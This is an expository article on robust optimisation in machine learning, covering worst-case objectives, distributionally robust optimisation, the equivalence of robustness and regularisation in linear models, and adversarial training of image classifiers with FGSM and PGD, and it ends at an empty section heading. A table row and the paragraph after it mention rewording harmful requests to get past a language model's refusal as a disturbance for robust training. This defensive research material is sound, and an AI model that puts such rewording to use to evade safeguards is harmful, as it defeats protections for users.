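# Robust optimisation in machine learning: training for the worst case

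## Worst-case training and how it differs from testing under attack

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematical optimisation that seeks decisions that hold up under the worst circumstances in a stated set. In machine learning, the decision is the choice of model, and the circumstances are the ways in which conditions in use may differ from the training data, such as a doctored image, a different mix of patients, or a robot joint with more friction than the simulator had. Ordinary training lowers the average error on the data as given, while robust training lowers the error under the worst disturbance the developer has chosen to guard against.

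### Average-case training and the robust objective

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which researchers write together as θ. Training needs a score for how wrong the model is on one example. That score is the loss, L(θ, x, y), where x is the input (the pixels of a photograph, say) and y is the correct answer (the label "cat"). The loss is small when the model with parameters θ gives y a high probability, and large when it does not. Average-case training, or empirical risk minimisation in the textbooks, means choosing the θ with the smallest mean loss over the n training examples:

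$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

This works very well as long as later inputs resemble the training data, but a low average is compatible with a terrible result on particular inputs. In the 2010s researchers found that image classifiers with excellent average scores would misread a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, responded by changing the objective itself. They let an adversary alter each input before the loss is computed:

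$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here δ is a disturbance added to the input and S is the uncertainty set, the collection of disturbances the model must withstand. For images they took S to be all changes that move no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. This is an example of a norm ball, meaning all changes whose size, in a chosen measure of length, is at most a fixed radius. The label y stays the same throughout, so whoever picks S is assuming that nothing in it changes the right answer. (Mądry and colleagues write the mean over the whole population of possible examples. Training only ever has a sample of them.)

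The formula's inner maximisation holds θ fixed and, for each example, searches for the disturbance that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to lower the loss under those disturbances. In practice the two steps alternate, in a procedure called adversarial training. The developer takes a batch of examples, runs an attack against the current model, replaces each input with its attacked version and takes an ordinary training step on the result. That step changes the model, so the old disturbances may no longer be the worst ones, and the attack has to run again on the next batch.

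The value of the inner maximum also measures how robust the model is, so the same expression can be used both to train a model and to evaluate a finished one. This makes the two uses easy to confuse.

### Two models, three conditions

Suppose a developer has two candidate models for a camera system that will run in clear weather, rain and fog, each a third of the time. The models' losses are as follows.

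| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 7 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 4 |

Average-case training picks A, because 3.0 is less than 3.33. Worst-case training picks B, because 4 is less than 7. (The table has a single maximum over three conditions, where the formula takes one maximum per example and then averages. The two agree if the conditions are three disturbances of one input.)

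Now suppose the developer trained for the average, has model A, and hires a tester to attack it. The tester tries fog and finds a loss of 7. This is useful to know and may lead the developer to start again with a different objective, but the test itself does not change A or lower its loss in fog.

In the same example, the worst-case choice can have a much higher mean loss. If fog has probability p, and clear weather and rain share the rest, model A's mean loss is 1 + 6p and model B's is 3 + p. A developer who minimises the mean loss should therefore choose B only when fog is present more than 40% of the time. Minimising the worst-case loss instead means choosing B however rare fog is, even at one day in a thousand, when B's mean loss is about three times A's. If the developer knows only that fog is present between 0 and 30% of the time, the worst mix in that range is 30% fog. The mean losses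 are then 2.8 for A and 3.3 for B, so A is the better choice. Minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set like this is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The strict worst-case approach and DRO are both "robust", but they lead to different models here because they use different uncertainty sets.

### What attacks and proofs can establish

For a fixed model the worst-case loss is a definite number, but with a large neural network nobody can usually compute it, because S contains far too many disturbances to try. What people can do is bracket it. If δ′ is any disturbance in S that an attack has produced, and U is any ceiling that a mathematician has proved for the whole set, then

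$$L(\theta, x+\delta', y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\ \le\ U$$

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a proof gives an upper bound. A tester who tries model A only in clear weather and rain learns only that its worst-case loss is at least 1. Trying fog raises that bound to 7. If somebody then proves that A's loss can never exceed 9, the worst-case loss lies between 7 and 9. More attacks may raise the lower bound and a sharper proof may reduce the upper one, but neither changes the model.

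The bounds reverse direction for accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 unaltered test images correctly. If an attack flips 30 of those predictions, worst-case accuracy is at most 70%, since a better attack might flip some of the others. A certificate is a proof that no disturbance in S changes a given prediction. If certificates cover 55 of the images, worst-case accuracy is at least 55%, and the remaining 15 images are undecided. The bounds also reverse for pointwise robustness, which *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, defines as the smallest disturbance size at which the classifier stops being robust on a given input. A successful attack of size 0.1 shows that this threshold is at most 0.1. On all these measures, a weak attack makes the model look better than it is.

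It is hard to know how far the loss found by an attack falls below the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from many random points and found that it kept ending at similar losses, which is encouraging. They also conceded that there could be isolated disturbances with much higher loss that the search never found.

### Building robustness in

In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) describe robust optimisation as "constructive rather than analytical", which captures the difference between training and testing. An analytical notion of robustness measures how much a given algorithm's output changes when something else changes. Their main example from machine learning is stability, which concerns how much the learned function changes when one record is deleted from the training set. Robust optimisation takes an algorithm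 and produces a different, more robust one. Applied to the naive method of minimising a linear classifier's training error, it yields the support vector machine, a standard classifier that people had long justified on other grounds. This is an instance of the equivalence between robustness and regularisation in linear models.

*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) draws the same distinction outside machine learning, contrasting robust optimisation with sensitivity analysis. In sensitivity analysis, an analyst first solves a problem and then works out how much the solution's objective value changes when the data shift a little. Testing a trained network under attack is closer to sensitivity analysis, although the changes need not be small.

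Robust statistics is a separate subject, despite the shared word, that protects estimates from bad records in the data. The mean and median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are both 3, but if a clerk types 100 in place of 5, the mean jumps to 22 while the median stays at 3. Xu and colleagues count robust statistics among the analytical approaches, because one of its main tools, the influence function, measures the effect of a tiny contamination on an estimate. That seems a little too neat, since statisticians also design estimators to resist contamination. More usefully, the two methods differ in how they handle a record with a very large loss. A robust statistician suspects an error and reduces the record's influence, whereas worst-case training puts more emphasis on it. The two methods can therefore have opposite effects on data with many wrong labels, and a developer who asks for "robustness" without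 saying which kind could get the wrong one.

Robust optimisation methods often perturb the training examples, which makes the two subjects look more alike than they are. In Xu and colleagues' account, the perturbed training examples stand in for test examples, which they treat as perturbed copies of the training data.

### Why a robustly trained model still needs testing

If the robust objective is close to zero, hardly any allowed disturbance can fool the model. Mądry and colleagues rightly call this a guarantee, but it holds only for the disturbances in S and only if the inner search finds the maximum.

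A classifier trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail on a rotated photograph, because rotation changes many pixels by a lot and so lies outside S, the set of changes used in training. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* notes more generally that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Mądry and colleagues listed better notions of visual similarity as future work.

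The search can fail even when the set is right. In the camera example, if a defect stops the inner search from trying fog, the worst loss it finds is 1 for model A and 3 for model B. Training then picks A, with an apparent worst-case loss of 1. Testing A with the same search gives 1 again, and only a stronger search would find A's loss of 7 in fog. With neural networks, training can itself cause the failure, because the optimiser can lower the loss that the search finds either by making the model robust or by making the search fail, and the training curve may look the same in both cases.

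A robustly trained model needs testing against stronger attacks than the ones used in its training. These should include attacks with more steps, more starting points and other search methods, as well as attacks designed against that particular defence. Early adversarial training relied on a fast, single-step attack, and by 2017 researchers had documented its shortcomings. Mądry and colleagues trained against a multi-step attack, projected gradient descent, then published their code and invited others to break their networks. The invitation was sensible, because many defences from the following years did well against their own designers' attacks but failed stronger tests.

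### Robust optimisation before machine learning

The minimax rule in statistics comes from Abraham Wald. In a 1939 paper, he set out a general theory of decisions from data and proposed choosing the rule with the smallest maximum risk, where risk means expected loss under a given true distribution. A 1945 paper connected this to game theory. Harold Freeman's entry in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, *Abraham Wald* (2008), mentions a disagreement over how much the idea owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, pictures the experimenter as playing against Nature, who picks the true distribution. He admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did when one knows nothing about its choice. He also showed that, under weak conditions,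 a minimax rule is the best rule on average for some least favourable distribution. In the camera example, that distribution is fog every day, and B is the best model for it.

The idea reached engineering and planning through linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. In 1973 A. L. Soyster let the coefficients of the constraints vary within given sets and required a solution that satisfied the constraints for all of those values. This amounts to setting every coefficient to its worst value at once, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call "extremely conservative". Their work in the late 1990s, along with that of Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues, started the modern field. They replaced the uncertain problem with its "robust counterpart", in which each constraint must hold for all data in the uncertainty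 set, and recommended ellipsoidal sets. An ellipsoid excludes the case where every coefficient takes its worst value at once, and computers can solve the resulting problem efficiently.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also gave a small cautionary example, a program with two variables in which every possible set of coefficients allows a solution with an objective value of 1, but no single solution works for all of them. A developer who has to release one model for all conditions can face the same difficulty.

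In their 2004 paper "The Price of Robustness", Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim focus on how much the objective value worsens when a solution must guard against uncertain data. They let the user set a budget Γ, the number of coefficients in a constraint that may stray from their expected values. At the maximum Γ, every uncertain coefficient may stray, as in Soyster's model. A smaller Γ gives a better objective value, and the solution is still fairly safe. If the J uncertain coefficients vary independently and symmetrically within their ranges, the probability of violating the constraint is at most e^(−Γ²/2J). With 100 uncertain coefficients, protection against any 30 of them straying limits that probability to about 1%.

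A robust solution can perform almost as well on the original data as one optimised for exactly those data. Bertsimas and colleagues built portfolios from ten assets and 300 months of past returns, using three kinds of uncertainty set, and compared them with portfolios from an exact method that minimised the probability of a loss on those data. On the original data, the exact method cut that probability by at most 2 or 3% compared with the better robust portfolios. After they altered every return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio beat the exact method's in every comparison. This was a single random trial, though they describe its results as typical. Solving 600 robust problems took under ten minutes, while solving eight exact ones took about 5.2 hours.

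In many linear programs, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly, which gives the true worst case. This is harder for neural networks because their loss can have many separate peaks within S. A developer usually has to rely on an attack that finds one peak, which may not be the highest, or a proof that overestimates the highest peak.

### What the uncertainty set may contain

In the min-max idea, δ can be something other than a change to an image. Researchers have applied the idea to at least seven kinds of thing.

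| What may vary | Example of a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Slightly altered pixels in a photograph |
| Distributions | A population with a different mix of groups |
| Dynamics | A robot that is heavier than its simulated version |
| Weights | Changes to a model's parameters after its release |
| Internal representations | A shift in the numbers that pass between a language model's layers |
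| Prompts | A harmful request reworded to get past a refusal |
| Preference data | Wrong or unrepresentative human judgements about which answer is better |

Sometimes the formula barely changes. When the disturbance is to the weights instead of the input, L(θ, x + δ, y) becomes L(θ + δ, x, y). When it is to the distribution, the maximum moves outside the average and is taken over whole populations, which is close to what Wald had in mind. When it is to preference data, the training records themselves are disturbed, which is the problem robust statistics addressed.

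Prompts are harder than images to fit into worst-case training. The set of small pixel changes has an exact definition, and a search can move through it in small steps. Nobody has a comparable definition of "every way a hostile user might phrase this request", and changing one word can change the meaning entirely. In practice, the uncertainty set is whatever prompts the training attack can produce, and a better attack enlarges it.

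## Linear models, where worst-case training equals regularisation

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds the results to a constant b (the intercept), and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of the total. The total is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. For this kind of model, a short formula gives the worst disturbance in a norm ball exactly, so there is no need to search for it. The formula also connects robust training to regularisation, the long-standing practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss so that the model does not fit the noise in its data, and for many common linear models the two are the same procedure.

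### The worst shift and the dual norm

The margin of a labelled example is y(w·x + b). It is positive when the prediction is right, and a larger margin leaves more room for error. A disturbance δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). If δ can be anything of size at most ε, the lowest margin an adversary can reach is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\;=\;y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u$$

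Here ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w, the largest value that w·u can take when u has size at most 1. The formula follows because every allowed δ is ε times such a u, so w·δ lies between −ε‖w‖∗ and ε‖w‖∗. Since a norm ball is symmetric, the adversary can choose either the u that attains the maximum or its negative, whichever lowers the margin, and the reduction is exactly ε‖w‖∗.

The dual norm depends on how the developer measures the size of a disturbance. If each feature may move by up to ε, the adversary moves all of them in the harmful direction, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, ‖w‖₂. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute moves, the adversary does the most harm by moving only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight, ‖w‖∞.

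A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and no intercept gives the input x = (1, 1), with label y = +1, a margin of 2 − 1 = 1. If each feature may move by 0.1, the worst input is (0.9, 1.1), with a margin of 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The formula gives the same drop, 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. In this example, the loss rises from 0 to 0.3. With a Euclidean limit of 0.1, the margin would fall by only about 0.22.

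These drops add up when there are many features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if d weights have average size m, the adversary can shift the total by εmd, which grows with d although no single feature moves by more than ε. The paper's logistic regression model, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. When the adversary could move every pixel by a quarter of its range, the error was 99%.

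### Support vector machines

Training involves many examples, so the developer also has to decide how much disturbance to allow across the whole data set. Xu and colleagues let the examples share one budget c, so that the sizes of all the disturbances together cannot exceed c. Their theorem requires that the data be non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier labels every training example correctly. For every w and b, the worst total hinge loss is then

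$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)+c\,\|w\|_*$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a support vector machine with a norm penalty, and c is the strength of the penalty.

The proof shows that c‖w‖∗ is both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case rise in total hinge loss. For the upper bound, suppose the adversary perturbs each example i by an amount cᵢ, where these amounts sum to at most c. The example's margin falls by at most cᵢ‖w‖∗, and its hinge loss rises by no more than its margin falls, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗. For the lower bound, non-separability guarantees that some example is misclassified. Its hinge loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls, so the adversary can raise the total loss by the full c‖w‖∗ by using the whole budget on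 that example.

If each example has its own budget ε instead, the adversary can attack all of them at once. Each hinge term has its own worst case, and the penalty stays inside it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

The table compares the two arrangements for four examples. The weights are w = (2, −1), so ‖w‖₁ = 3, and features may move by up to 0.1.

| Margin | Hinge loss | Shared budget of 0.1 | Separate budgets of 0.1 |
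|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Separate budgets allow n times as much disturbance in total, so they can push the weights towards zero up to n times as hard. The resulting classifier is more conservative, and Xu and colleagues think it is often too conservative. Separate budgets allow every example to be disturbed in the most harmful direction at once, which is unlikely if the disturbances are ordinary noise. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which plain norm-regularised classifiers often did better than those trained with separate budgets when the noise was neutral.

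Goodfellow and colleagues seem to disagree because they compare different amounts when they call an added L1 penalty "more worst case" than adversarial training. They compare separate budgets of ε with a penalty of ε‖w‖₁ on the *mean* loss, which is nε‖w‖₁ on the total. In the table, that penalty would add 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and give 3.3, compared with 3.0 for separate budgets. The difference comes from the first example, whose margin is so large that the disturbance does no harm. An added penalty still counts for such an example, even though a penalty inside the hinge would have no effect.

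This is also why the theorem needs non-separable data. If the data set contained only the first example, a shared budget of 0.1 would leave the loss at zero, but the penalty would still add 0.3. The condition can fail in practice because many support vector machines use a kernel, which maps inputs to a larger set of features before applying a linear rule, and with the popular Gaussian kernel the training data are always separable. The penalised objective is then only an upper bound on the worst case.

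The textbook support vector machine penalises the squared Euclidean norm rather than the norm itself. A developer can obtain largely the same models with either penalty, because for every strength of one, some strength of the other has the same solution. But the coefficient in the software no longer equals the disturbance budget.

Xu and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data when there is no adversary. They pair test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie within a distance c. Each paired test example is a slightly disturbed training example, which the penalty covers, and the share of test examples that can be paired tends to 1 as the data set grows. However, the proof divides the input space into small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. The argument therefore probably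 describes the limit of infinite data better than any realistic data set a developer will have.

### Regression, the Lasso and ridge

In linear regression the model predicts a number, and the coefficients β play the part of w. Let X be the table of inputs, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, and let y be the list of targets. Least squares minimises the length of the list of errors, ‖y − Xβ‖₂. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let an adversary alter every column of X, with a separate limit cⱼ on the Euclidean length of the change to column j. They prove that

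$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le c_j}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2\;=\;\|y-X\beta\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$$

where Δ is the table whose columns are the δⱼ. When all the limits are equal, the right-hand side is a form of the Lasso, a method popular because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. (The usual Lasso squares the error term. As with the support vector machine, this changes the meaning of the coefficient but not the range of solutions.)

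The worst disturbance shifts every column parallel to the vector of existing errors. Suppose two examples have errors 3 and 4, so the error vector has length 5, and β = (2, −1) with both limits at 0.1. The adversary shifts the first column by 0.1 against the direction of the errors and the second by 0.1 along it. The error vector keeps its direction and grows by 0.2 + 0.1, to a length of 5.3. The robust view also gives some intuition for why some coefficients are zero, since a feature gets a non-zero coefficient only if it stays useful under every disturbance allowed to it.

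If the adversary's changes are instead limited jointly, so that the root of their summed squares across the whole table is at most c, the worst case is ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₂. This is the unsquared form of ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients but usually sets none to zero. In the example, the error length rises to about 5.22. So choosing between the Lasso and ridge can be read as choosing between noise with a known bound for each feature and noise with only an overall bound.

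Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) show in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* that only some robust regressions are equivalent to penalised ones. Suppose the loss combines the errors in a p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers) and the budget limits the q-norm of all the entries of Δ. The worst case is guaranteed to equal the loss plus a norm penalty only if p is 1, q or infinity. For least squares p is 2, so among these sets only the ridge-type one, with q = 2, guarantees this equality.

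The equivalence fails for one natural set, in which every entry of the table may move by up to 0.1. In the two-example case, each error grows by 0.1 × 3, to 3.3 and 4.3, and the length becomes 5.420. The best general bounds in terms of a penalty are 5.3 and 5.424, and the gap between such bounds widens as the number of examples grows. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when the equivalence fails, the robust and penalised problems may have no solution in common at any penalty strength. If the loss is the sum of absolute errors, the equivalence holds even with separate budgets. The absolute value has no flat part, so every error rises by the full amount, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus n times the penalty.

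Letting every entry move separately is adversarial training for linear regression. This does not match the Lasso exactly, but *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) found that it also gives sparse solutions, which change in almost the same way as the Lasso's as the disturbance budget grows. The methods differ more when there are more coefficients than examples, so that many models fit the data perfectly. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) proves that for every budget below some threshold, adversarial training returns the perfectly fitting model with the smallest norm. The Lasso and ridge regression approach such a model only as their penalties go to zero. With a small budget, adversarial training therefore still fits the training data exactly, including the noise.

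The equivalence alone is also not a reason to prefer any particular norm penalty. In their most general result, Bertsimas and Copenhaver start with any norm penalty and construct an uncertainty set that produces it. A robust interpretation therefore supports a penalty only if the set describes disturbances that could plausibly occur.

### Moving the data: Wasserstein distance

So far the adversary has moved individual examples. In distributionally robust optimisation it chooses a whole distribution near the observed data, which requires a measure of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability, where moving an amount of probability costs that amount times the distance it travels:

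$$W(Q,P)=\inf_{\Pi}\int d(\xi,\xi')\,\Pi(d\xi,d\xi')$$

Here ξ is an input together with its label, d is the distance between two such points, and Π is a transport plan, which specifies how much probability moves from each point in P to each point in Q. In a data set of four examples, each has probability 1/4, so moving one of them by 0.4 gives an average distance of 0.1, the same as moving all four by 0.1. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution that can be reached by moving the data an average distance of at most ρ, so it works much like a shared budget of nρ for the total distance that n examples can move.

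Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, show that for linear classifiers the worst expected loss over this ball is again a mean loss plus a norm penalty:

$$\sup_{W(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(y\,w\cdot x)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\rho\,\mathrm{lip}(L)\,\|w\|_*$$

P̂ is the distribution of the training data, and lip(L) is the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for the hinge and logistic losses. The result requires that the loss is convex with a bounded slope, that inputs can take any value, and that labels stay fixed. Similar results hold for regression with losses such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

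The conditions no longer include non-separability because the adversary can now split an example. Suppose again that the data set's only example has margin 2, with w = (2, −1) and ρ = 0.1. Moving the whole example by 0.1 leaves the hinge loss at 0. But the adversary can instead move 1% of the example's probability by a distance of 10, which keeps the average distance at 0.1. That portion's margin falls by 30 to −28, so its hinge loss is 29 and the mean loss rises to 0.29. Moving smaller portions further brings the mean loss arbitrarily close to 0.3, the value in the formula.

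If the features in the example are pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 10 is impossible, and the penalty may overstate the danger. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that ordinary regularisation amounts to assuming that every recorded label is exact, which they consider untenable in most applications. They also allow label changes at a finite cost, which gives a problem that is still efficient to solve but no longer reduces to a plain norm penalty.

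The slope of squared error has no upper limit, so moving a small enough fraction of the data far enough can raise the mean loss without limit. Higher-order Wasserstein distances prevent this by penalising long moves more heavily. The order-2 distance limits the root-mean-square distance moved, which is a budget shared across the data, while the order-∞ distance limits how far any part of the data may move, which gives each point a separate budget. According to *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026), order 2 leads to the square-root Lasso, the unsquared form met above, and order ∞ leads to adversarial training.

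### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose a penalty's strength by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. The robust view gives them a way to interpret that strength. For the hinge and logistic losses, the coefficient of a penalty added to the mean loss is the Wasserstein radius, in the units of the data. Xu and colleagues suggest setting their budget c to the expected total disturbance, or choosing it by splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

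One could also make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, which would guarantee a limit on the expected loss on new data. But with d features, the required radius shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/(d+1)), so with nine features, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues report a result by Blanchet and others that a radius shrinking like n^(−1/2), which halves with four times the data, is asymptotically optimal even though the ball is too small to reliably contain the true distribution. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) derives penalty strengths on this basis for the square-root Lasso and logistic regression. The best radius for learning from a sample therefore doesn't cover everything that might go wrong, and a developer who expects conditions to change after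 release would need to allow for that separately.

### What fails for neural networks

All these results depend on a linear model responding to a disturbance in the same way at every input. The most harmful direction depends only on w and the label, and the worst disturbance always reduces the margin by ε‖w‖∗. In a neural network, the most harmful direction varies from input to input and can change as the disturbance grows, so the inner maximisation generally has no closed form.

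A norm penalty on the weights is a poor replacement for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on handwritten digits from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. With an L1 penalty on the network's first layer instead, a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

Part of the Wasserstein result still holds as an inequality. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) shows that the worst expected loss is at most the mean loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the input space. The two are equal if the loss is convex in the input and inputs are unrestricted, but a network's loss is generally not convex. Finding the steepest slope is NP-hard even for some convex losses, so no known efficient method always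 works. For smooth nonlinear models, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) shows that worst-case training is approximately equivalent to penalising the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. The approximation becomes exact only as the radius shrinks to zero, so it gives no guarantee at the larger radii a developer may care about.

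## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Image classifiers built from neural networks are the most studied case of worst-case training. No formula gives the worst disturbance for these classifiers, so training has to search for it. The uncertainty set is usually the norm ball in which every pixel value may change by up to ε.

### Adversarial examples and one-step training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images that a network misclassifies after a barely visible change. They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that made the network output that label. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label a set of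 unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average change was less than two steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, yet 51% of the classifications were still correct. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Harmful directions are rare, so the inner maximisation needs a search rather than a few random samples from the ball. Adversarial changes made for one network also caused errors in others, including some trained on different data, although the share that did so ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

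In the same work, Szegedy and colleagues made a first attempt at training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and mixed the pool into the original data. Error on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%, from 1.6% with an ordinary weight penalty. But each example required its own slow optimisation, which made the method impractical for large networks.

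Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. The resulting perturbation is the worst case derived earlier for linear classifiers, but for a neural network it is a reliable approximation of the worst case only if the loss is close to linear across the whole ball.

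Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images equally. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a digit classifier's error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%. However, they measured the improvement with the same one-step attack they had trained on, and later work showed that this can be badly misleading.

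### Projected gradient descent

For each training image, Mądry and colleagues took several small steps instead of one large one. Their main test on photographs used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and each could change by up to 8, a radius usually written as 8/255.

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
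3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original to the edge of its range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven moves.
6. Update the model's parameters with an ordinary training step, using the altered image and the original label.

In symbols, with α for the step size, each pass through steps 2 to 4 is

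$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

The name, projected gradient descent (PGD), comes from the general optimisation method, although here the search climbs the loss.

A pixel with value 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the loss rises with its brightness. The first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, so the projection clips it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. If the sign changes, the next step takes it back to 106. Moving thousands of other pixels at once may change which direction raises the loss, but the one-step attack cannot adjust for this because it moves the pixel straight to 92 or 108 using only the gradient at the original image.

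For MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 attack steps of size 0.01. They saw no benefit in attacking an image from several starting points during training, because each pass through the data already starts the attack from a new random point.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 6 treats the disturbance as fixed while it changes the parameters. But the worst disturbance depends on the parameters, so it isn't obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which it does. Write the worst-case loss on one image as φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over δ in S. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single disturbance δ* attains the maximum, then

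$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

When θ changes slightly, the adversary gains almost nothing by adjusting a disturbance that was already optimal, so the developer can ignore the adjustment. For example, suppose the loss is (θ + δ)², with δ between −1 and 1 and θ = 2. The loss is highest at δ = 1. With δ fixed there, the slope in θ is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. The worst-case loss near θ = 2 is (θ + 1)², which also has slope 6 at θ = 2.

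Real networks break the theorem's assumptions. Their most common components have kinks, so the loss is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues reply that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local peak. They argue that this peak is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the step makes progress against an adversary confined to that region. The argument is reasonable, but it establishes less than progress on the robust objective. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a suboptimal disturbance can even give a zero gradient, which stops training although the worst-case loss could still fall.

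A gradient step can also raise the worst-case loss when several disturbances tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of the worst disturbances lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. Suppose, for example, that two disturbances tie, and that changing two parameters by u and v changes the first loss by 2u + v and the second by −u + v. If the search returns only the first disturbance, a gradient step might be u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The first loss falls by 0.5 but the second rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.1. A smaller step in the same direction would still raise it, but by less. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses.

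Latorre and colleagues propose a method for finding a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They also report that ordinary PGD training still gives better results on networks with the usual components, and that current theory can't explain why. The evidence for PGD training is therefore mostly experimental.

### Evidence that the search works

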